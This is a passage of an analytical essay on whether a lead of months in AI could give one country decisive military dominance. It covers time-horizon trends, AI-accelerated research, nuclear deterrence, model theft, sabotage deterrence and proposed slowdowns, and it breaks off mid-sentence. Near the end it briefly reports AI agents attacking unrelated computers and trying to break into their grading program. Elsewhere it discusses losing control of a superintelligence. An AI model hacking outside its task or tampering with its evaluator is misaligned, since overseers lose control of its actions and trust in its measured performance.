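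Secrets can get out through leaks and spies, or because a company sells products that others can copy. Kokotajlo expected spying to speed up much less than research, because it would still depend on human spies in human organisations. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A project also would not have to sell its best work immediately. The AI company DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than a single company.

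Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies becoming secretive. The front-runner starts a year ahead, and leaks cut its lead to six months, but by then everything is moving very fast. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he had assumed, the correct figure is 5 to 50 years, so only the upper part of the range would reach his threshold of 30 years.

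### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later took much of this back, writing in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had made a "big mistake". He still thought that faster progress shortens the lead needed for a decisive advantage. But he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, and had overlooked that faster progress also shortens the leader's lead in time.

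Suppose first that every project keeps all its ideas secret and doubles its stock of them every year. The leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100, so the follower is one year behind. Two years later they have 800 and 400. The leader is now 400 ideas ahead instead of 100, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the car that set off three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead.

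In practice, much research is public. Suppose public research produces 9 new ideas a year and each project finds 1 more on its own, so a follower learns 10 a year. A leader with 30 secret ideas is then three years ahead. If all research speeds up tenfold, public research produces 90 ideas a year, the follower finds 10, and the leader, which is slightly better, finds 12. After a year the leader has 32 secret ideas, but the follower now learns 100 ideas a year, so it is only about four months behind. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

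This undoes most of the 2019 argument. If progress speeds up tenfold, the lead needed falls from 30 years to 3, but the leader's actual lead falls from 3 years to about four months, because its secrets still amount to about three years of progress at the old rate. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of all progress, keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

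The conclusion depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secrets. In Kokotajlo's example, a leader that could lose its lead in this way got 90 per cent of its new ideas from public sources. He thought doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage. He also quoted Christiano, who agreed that a major country could pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time if progress sped up. Christiano's doubts were about companies, so they weaken the argument about a single project more than the argument against slowing down, which is about countries.

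### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on tasks and times how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can do. The model usually works several times faster than a person, as METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

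The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a seven-month lead, which is close to common estimates of the American lead over China, is almost two doublings, so the leader's AI could do tasks roughly four times as long as the follower's. If the follower's best model can do a job that takes a person one working day, the leader's can do one that takes most of a working week.

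An earlier analysis by METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled only about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace a seven-month lead was worth one doubling, and it is now worth about two. Kokotajlo's correction applies here too, because a follower two doublings behind would once have needed 14 months to catch up and would now need about seven.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this matters less for comparing two countries, since it would probably shift both countries' models the same way.

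It is harder to say how much ability a doubling represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fourfold difference in task length can therefore be a large or a small difference in ability, depending on how long the tasks are.

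Above all, the time horizon does not measure military power. METR's standard tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. An AI that can complete programming tasks four times as long does not make an army four times as strong, and nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

METR has also tested models on tasks that need more judgement, and they did worse. When researchers asked models to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Inventing a new kind of weapon probably takes a lot of this kind of judgement.

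### AI that speeds up AI research

People who think a lead of months could be decisive usually have in mind a feedback loop in which better AI helps build still better AI. The loop has started, at least at one company. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, with access to staff and internal test scores. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Their best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) They saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress within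 12 months, but their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and they were not confident in it.

As with the two cars, a twofold speed-up doubles the leader's advantage in ability but leaves its lead in time unchanged. Suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough to double the speed of research, and the follower's AI reaches the same point seven months later. In those seven months the leader makes 14 months of ordinary progress and the follower makes seven, so the gap grows from seven months of ordinary progress to 14. But the follower's research now runs at double speed too, so it covers those 14 months of progress in seven.

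The gap in time would grow only if the loop worked better for the leader than it later would for the follower, for instance because the leader had many more chips to run its AI researchers. It would shrink if ideas leaked, which the companies clearly care about. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had also finished several unreleased models that were better than any available to the public. This is much like the quiet phase that Kokotajlo imagined in 2019, and it makes his correction somewhat less damaging to his original argument, because a follower cannot easily learn from models and ideas it never sees. It also means that comparing public models may understate the lead.

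Some critics doubt that the loop is as strong as METR's report suggests. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that Anthropic's acceleration came partly from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, was not the cause. But training compute is only one input, and outsiders cannot settle the question because so much of the evidence is redacted.

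Naam's main complaint is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He adds that from June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied.

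OpenAI's own figures give some support to both sides. *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose quickly, from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. But the rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users, and the company said that humans remained central.

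Another figure from Anthropic suggests that the loop has limits. Staff who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These self-reports come from informal polls and may be much too high. But even if the true figure is half that, individual productivity has risen far more than the pace of progress, which has roughly doubled. Presumably the researchers still have to wait for experiments, computing power and one another.

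### From faster research to better weapons

If waiting matters in AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers, it should matter much more in weapons development. Suppose a new missile takes ten years to develop, with six for research and design and four for building prototypes, testing them and setting up production. An AI that makes research and design a hundred times faster cuts that stage to about three weeks. The programme still takes a little over four years, so it is only about 2.5 times faster overall. To make it 50 times faster, the leader would also have to cut the building, testing and production setup to about seven weeks.

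AI might shorten the physical part too, since good simulations can replace some tests and better designs need fewer prototypes. But somebody still has to mine the materials, make the parts and fly the missile to see whether it works. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review made the same point, noting that turning ideas into abilities takes unusually few resources in software, but that AI must eventually produce something other than software to be a strategic threat.

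Aschenbrenner gives the most ambitious answer in Situational Awareness, where he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He pictures an army going from horses and rifles to modern tanks within a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that. He thinks robots would do the physical work, and robot factories would build more robot factories and produce billions of drones.

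A century of progress in a decade is a speed of *s* = 10. At that speed, a one-year lead is worth ten years of twentieth-century progress, and a lead of two to three years is worth 20 to 30, about the gap in the Gulf War. This fits the upper end of his claim that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. A seven-month lead would be worth about six years, which is a serious gap but much smaller than the one in 1991.

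Factory growth looks slower still. Aschenbrenner suggests that economies might grow by tens of per cent a year and that the leader would far outproduce its rivals "within at most a decade". But if two equal powers went through the same boom seven months apart, each growing at 30 per cent a year, the leader's economy would be about 17 per cent larger than the follower's, which would not make the follower's position hopeless. Weapons factories could grow faster than the wider economy, but existing industry would have to build the first ones. That can be slow even when the design is known, as it was with the American nuclear arsenal after 1945.

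Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in a few months. In his examples for this case, which rely less on factories, the leader could use superhuman hacking to shut down the other side's military, or limited swarms of drones to threaten its leaders. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions that could slow things down", but thinks a decisive advantage does not require anything godlike.

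Hacking is the strongest of these examples. An AI can find a flaw in a military network and write a program to exploit it without a factory, and the leader can copy the program at almost no cost. METR's tasks also test cybersecurity, so the measured speed of AI progress is better evidence about hacking than about missiles. But the follower's AI can look for the same flaws and repair them, and a country that knows it is behind can disconnect its most important systems.

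Expectations of a fast loop have become much more common. Kokotajlo said in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that AI systems from such a loop could develop new weapons very quickly and easily overpower human civilisation. Mother Jones adds that most people in the same circles think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. Cotra's claim is about AI against humanity, and it would apply to two countries only if one went through the loop well before the other and kept control of the resulting systems.

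### What a seven-month lead could be worth

The table shows what seven months would be worth if the follower stays exactly seven months behind while military technology speeds up.

| Speed of military progress, compared with the twentieth century | A seven-month lead is worth |
|---|---|
| The same | 7 months |
| 2 times | 14 months |
| 10 times | about 6 years |
| 51 times | 30 years |
| 100 times | about 58 years |

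The second row borrows METR's estimate for AI research at Anthropic and supposes that weapons research speeds up as much. That is generous, because much weapons research involves physical testing. The third row uses Aschenbrenner's figure of a century of progress in a decade. The fourth row is the first in which a lead of months matches the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought necessary, and it is near the middle of Christiano's range of 10 to 100.

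If most new ideas become available to everyone, even the lower rows of the table no longer hold. The leader's secrets would then be worth about seven months of progress at the old speed, however fast progress becomes. At ten times the old speed, the follower would make that up in about three weeks.

A seven-month lead could amount to decades if weapons development, including building and testing, became about fifty times faster and the leader kept nearly all its discoveries secret. Both are possible, since robots that build robots might eventually provide the speed-up and companies are already more secretive than they were in 2019. But the measured speed-up is about twofold and covers only AI research, and a gap of one to six years is a more defensible guess for the early stages. A gap of that size could still hurt a rival badly in hacking and in other fields where a design can be used without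 a factory.

If the feedback loop does take off, a seven-month lead at its fastest point would be worth many times what the same lead is worth today. Being ahead then would matter far more than being ahead now, unless the follower could use those months to copy the leader or attack it.

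## Whether a lead can be turned into lasting dominance

Even if one country gets far ahead and its AI can design weapons that no rival can match, the country still has to neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons or make them irrelevant, and build what its AI has designed before the rival catches up. Meanwhile it has to stop the rival from stealing its models, survive sabotage and keep control of its own AI. Its leaders also have to decide to use the advantage.

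Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that there is a threshold level of AI that beats everything below it, though people who favour racing often picture one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) They grant that a country with very advanced AI could defeat one with today's AI. But if AI improves in many small steps, a country at level 30 might easily defeat a rival at level 15 and still be unable to defeat one at level 29. The outcome depends on the gap between the two, and close competitors in a race may never get far enough apart.

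### Nuclear retaliation

A nuclear power can hold off a much stronger rival as long as some of its weapons would survive a first attack and reach the attacker's cities. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours that an attacker could remove it in three ways: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the links its leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down whatever they launch. They expect all three to stay very hard.

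Submarines are probably the hardest target. They move through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Russia and China also drive missiles around on trucks. AI could search satellite images for the trucks much faster than human analysts, but either country can hang netting over roads and build decoys without advanced AI. Cutting communications between leaders and their nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

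The attacker also needs near-perfect results. If the rival has 300 missiles and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. With a missile defence that stops half of the survivors, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 22 per cent. In reality, one new kind of decoy could fool the whole system, so the chances would not be independent, and nobody can test such an attack beforehand.

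*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest case that a leader in AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A leader could then afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be more willing to order it.

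Pimpale's argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal, even without counting any cheap decoys the rival adds.

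Even the tenfold fall is ambitious. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that for free, rockets would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of what they do now. Pimpale replies that much of the remaining spending also pays for engineers' work, including designing and testing the components the companies buy. A device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. That makes a tenfold fall possible, but a hundredfold fall would probably need cheaper physical work too, and his forecast does not rely on robots.

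A rival would also have time to respond, because it would see thousands of satellites going up years before they were ready, although Pimpale thinks it might be unable to afford enough new missiles. Winter-Levy worries more about an advance that nobody can see, such as AI that suddenly makes much better use of intelligence a country already collects. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, adds that progress used to be slow enough for rivals to secure their forces, but might not be if AI took over weapons research. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast leap could change their conclusion. For a country only months ahead, the case against lasting dominance still looks stronger, because the country would have to build, trust and use the whole system before its rival hid a few more submarines.

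A leader might settle for an imperfect disarming strike. American policy has long treated partial success as worth having, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts a disarming strike as a decisive strategic advantage if the attacker suffers no "unacceptable damage", and how much is unacceptable is a political judgement. The leader could also threaten the strike without launching it. But a frightened rival may put its missiles on hair-trigger alert or hand more decisions to machines. Horowitz (2026), in the Texas National Security Review, expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be more likely to automate in dangerous ways.

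The record suggests that a leader would struggle to get around a rival's nuclear weapons by using its wealth or its hackers. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still cannot make it give way on what it cares about most. He allows that a superintelligence might find forms of pressure that nobody has tried. The leader would also face far less resistance from the many countries without nuclear weapons, so it might dominate much of the world while its nuclear rivals stayed independent.

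### Spreading the technology

The leader also has little time to use its advantage. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models now score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese companies to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and he doubts that the United States would keep a monopoly unless its advantage were immediately decisive.

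Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a reason to think a technological lead wouldn't immediately turn into dominance. He argues that countries become great powers by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies, and that being first to invent them matters less. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* he says that this spread has often taken four or five decades. Early factories drove their machines with shafts and belts from one central steam engine. Electricity raised productivity only after owners had changed the layout so that each machine had its own power. The change also required power stations and companies to run them. Ding thinks Britain industrialised first more because its people had a higher average level of technical skill than because of inventors like James Watt.

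On this view, the country with the best AI could gain less than one that uses slightly worse AI everywhere. It is unclear whether this favours the US or China. Ding thinks China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, and said in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) that China was still a fast follower in AI. But McGee, in *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, describes Chinese companies putting "good enough" AI into factories and hospitals while American ones spend on superintelligence. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Allan Dafoe also doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance, which they think depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

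The obvious reply is that a superintelligence, unlike electricity, could redesign a factory. Wang heard a crude version of this at a party in San Francisco, where someone told him not to worry about manufacturing because "AI will solve it for us". Pimpale makes the case more carefully, noting that much of a weapon's cost comes from design, paperwork and regulatory compliance, and that staff with security clearances are scarce and expensive. An AI would need clearance only once, and a company could then run as many copies as it liked.

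This deals well with the shortage of skill, which is central to Ding's theory, because a country could copy a skilled AI onto every suitable chip it owned, as Britain could not do with its mechanics. It deals less well with the other delays. Someone still has to rebuild the factories, and owners, regulators and generals have to agree to the changes. Winter-Levy says armies also rarely adopt new technology as fast as it appears, because they have to test it and rewrite their doctrine. Ding's thesis is therefore a strong objection to dominance through industry and mass-produced weapons within a year or two, but it applies much less to a sudden cyberattack. It also suggests that a slowdown at the frontier would leave much of a country's power intact, since the country could keep spreading the use of the models it already has.

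### Theft

A follower can catch up by stealing the leader's model, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security, in which a company at the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of well-equipped states. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thought China very likely could steal a model if it wanted to.

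The leader could improve its security, perhaps by using its own AI to look for flaws in its defences. Nobody knows yet whether AI will be more useful to those stealing models or to those protecting them. Theft alone would not make two countries equal, because the thief also needs enough chips and people who can run and improve the model. By 80,000 Hours' count, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so if both countries ran the same model on all their chips, the United States would have about 16 copies for every Chinese one. The stolen copy would also go out of date quickly if the leader's AI were improving itself fast.

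A leader with far more chips therefore has less to fear from theft than one whose only advantage is a better model. But theft still makes premise 3 harder to defend, because a decisive advantage may require a very large gap in AI quality, and a successful theft would close that gap for at least a while.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A rival that cannot copy a project may try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence based on this threat. They argue that rivals have a reason to stop a state on the verge of superintelligence because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the result and would endanger everyone if it loses control.

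Rivals could start by secretly sabotaging training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists attacks on chip supplies. If every state expects this response, none gains much from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

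Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make a good case in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such attacks are possible. They point out that the data centres for frontier AI are too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The main criticism is that nobody would know when to attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual. Wildeford and Delaney ask which of many small American advances China would treat as intolerable. China might not see the important advance if companies hid their data centres or spread training across many sites. China's threat to attack may not be believable either. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk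 of domination to the risk of nuclear war. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the proposal with the usual conditions for stable deterrence and concludes that it falls short.

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid suspicion and might start a war by mistake. In an earlier essay, he and two colleagues noticed a gap in the logic of threatening sabotage. A state that stops its project for fear of sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

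Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could draw the line at the point where AIs do the research on their successors with no human help. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give rivals time to act. They also think a vague threat can work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly what attack would bring a nuclear response. They blame the race itself for the danger of war, because states would consider sabotage even if nobody had written a theory of it.

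The critics are probably right that such threats are a poor way to keep the peace, but this does not make the third premise sound. An uncertain threat may not deter a leader from trying, yet still make the attempt likely enough to fail. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that a few months of sabotage would achieve much. But for a rival only six months behind, a few months would be most of the time it needs to catch up.

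Physical protection gives defenders of the premise a better answer. Mazarr wants countries to hide, scatter and harden their AI systems so that nobody can hope to win by striking first. MAIM depends on leaving them exposed, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 so that both stayed vulnerable. If the leader protects its data centres and the follower can't, the leader's chances of turning its lead into dominance improve considerably. But the protection takes time and money to build, and a follower that sees it under construction has a reason to attack before it is finished.

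### Keeping control of the AI

A country has no decisive strategic advantage if its own AI has stopped obeying it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this undermines the most popular route to a large lead, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The loop could put the leader far ahead, but it runs fastest when people do the least checking, which makes losing control of the AI more likely.

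They borrow a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its builders know how to control the most capable system they have made. Safety research raises the level of capability they can control, and ordinary AI research raises the level they have built. If a race doubles the speed of progress, each generation of AI lasts half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it and get half as much safety work out of it.

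The best case for the leader is that more capable AI is also better at safety research, and that researchers learn most from studying the systems they are worried about. A leader could even use its lead to pause for a few months and have its AIs work only on safety. That is probably the most valuable use of a lead, but it means slowing down, which the leader must not do according to the argument under examination.

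Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful country has a 60 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of it. Its chance of a controlled victory is 54 per cent. If racing raises its chance of being first to 80 per cent but lowers its chance of keeping control to 60 per cent, its chance of a controlled victory falls to 48 per cent. The chance that it wins the race and then loses control rises from 6 to 32 per cent. Someone who thinks racing would lower the chance of keeping control only to 80 per cent gets a 64 per cent chance of a controlled victory, and should prefer to race unless they think losing control is much worse than losing to a rival. So the disagreement depends heavily on how difficult AI is to control, which can't be determined from the history of conquest or the size of the lead.

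### What the winner does next

Suppose the leader manages all this and has AGI a year before China. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks, "Then what?" Once AGI exists, other countries know it is possible, have something to copy or steal, and have strong reasons to hurry. Gwern wants people who favour a race to say what they would do with that year, and doubts that governments would choose anything more than an easy stopgap.

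The leader could try to keep its lead with a huge hacking campaign against Chinese AI projects. This might delay them, but the leader would have to keep it up indefinitely, and China could retaliate with its own hacking or with missiles. Gwern also imagines the leader lobbying the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, but China has nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Sharing or licensing the AI would avoid a war, but a leader willing to do that could have offered it before the race. Or the leader could use its AGI to grow very fast for a year and then face a rival with AGI of its own.

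Gwern thinks asking the AGI for a better plan does not help much if the only workable plans are ones the leader has already refused to carry out. A superintelligence might think of a plan that no human has, but that possibility is a weak reason to accept the risks of a race.

Two other answers are stronger. Aschenbrenner argues that democracies should use the lead to bargain for a nonproliferation agreement. This requires no conquest, but a rival that expects its own AGI within a year may prefer to wait. The other answer is that the rival would never catch up, because the leader would have superintelligence by the time the rival had AGI. This only works if a year's lead would be decisive by then.

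The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, and a future president might be just as unwilling to act. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were enough to launch hundreds of warheads. Writers in Lawfare conclude that "short of preemptive conquest of a peaceful competitor, there is no finish line". *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, none had a clear answer.

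Defenders of the argument fear a Chinese lead because China's leaders might have fewer scruples, but Gwern's question applies to China too. A Chinese government a year ahead would still have to find American submarines in the open ocean, guard its models against American spies, and keep control of its own AI. The harder it is to turn a lead into dominance, the less the United States would lose by falling somewhat behind, even if China's leaders were willing to do anything.

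### What the East India Company also faced

The Company faced several of these problems. Its rivals formed alliances against it and hired Europeans to teach them its methods, much as a rival might steal an AI model. After its victory at Plassey, it needed decades to spread its advantage by setting up tax offices, pensions and supply lines. Its leaders also disagreed about whether to use their power. The directors in London worried about the cost of Richard Wellesley's wars and recalled him in 1805, but by then he had beaten Tipu and Sindia.

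Nuclear retaliation makes a small advantage less useful for conquest than it was for the Company. The Company could lose an army and try again, but a country that attacked a nuclear rival and missed even one of the rival's submarines could lose many of its largest cities within the hour.

The risk of losing control of a superintelligence is also largely new, although the East India Company did lose control of the force that had won it India. In 1857 much of its Bengal army rebelled. Britain defeated the rebels with troops from home, from other parts of the empire and from the Punjab, and in 1858 the Crown took over the government of India. The rebels had much the same training as the soldiers sent against them, whereas a government whose superintelligence turned on it would have no comparable force in reserve.

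## What a slowdown by one country would cost its lead

American politicians and AI companies are now arguing about the fourth premise, that a country slowing down alone loses its lead. Several heads of American AI companies want to slow down, but President Trump does not, because China is only months behind.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has begun to help build its own successors. The other is an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

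Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous AI might behave. Today's models are capable enough to be worth studying. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has promised to do this unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

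The size of the American lead limits how far the second step can go. In a passage quoted by Bauschard, Amodei argues that if Chinese projects pulled ahead, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore also wants to widen the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and by preventing the theft and copying of American models. According to Kumari, he believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

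Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Trump rejected a slowdown, Altman suggested the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

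Some critics, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct was right. China's state-backed newspaper Global Times instead called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic*. The first complaint is about the plan's pacing, which would help China catch up, and the second is about its chip controls, which would make catching up harder.

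The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. It could do both if the measures against China slow China more than pacing slows the United States. The newspaper also cites a mathematical model of a two-player race in which the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. But even if having fewer chips didn't make China want to stop, it would still make China sprint more slowly.

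### How far ahead the United States is

The most widely used estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into one index of ability. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The range is wide partly because companies release new models months apart. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model in June that matches the best American model of January. The gap that day is five months. If no better Chinese model appears by December, the gap grows to eleven months, even when both countries are progressing at the same rate as before. A figure from a single month can therefore make China look close behind or far behind.

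In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure the gap. Epoch's figure measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The other measure is a forecast of how long China will need to match today's best American model, which depends on China's future speed. The forecast matters more for a slowdown, and it could be well above seven months if Chinese companies are about to lose access to chips.

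Other measurements are mostly close to Epoch's. The UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download, four to seven months behind, according to NDTV. It had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best American ones, but Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint test by the American and British governments placed it about six months behind in cyber abilities. That result contradicts Moonshot's claim and is consistent with Epoch's measurements. Government tests are a useful check on developers' claims because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests.

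The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in November 2026 the best public American model scored 65 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese one scored 47. It also reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which accounts for a little of the difference in scores.

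All these comparisons leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), warned that the gap might really be widening because American companies keep so many models private, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, bringing it to nine, because Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly. The two months are the writer's personal estimate.

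### What sixteen times the computing power is worth

The American advantage in computing power is 16-fold even after counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used past trends in AI to estimate that this advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead.

Each doubling of computing power buys roughly the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so 13 months works out at three and a quarter months per doubling. If *R* is the ratio between the two sides' computing power, the expected lead in months is
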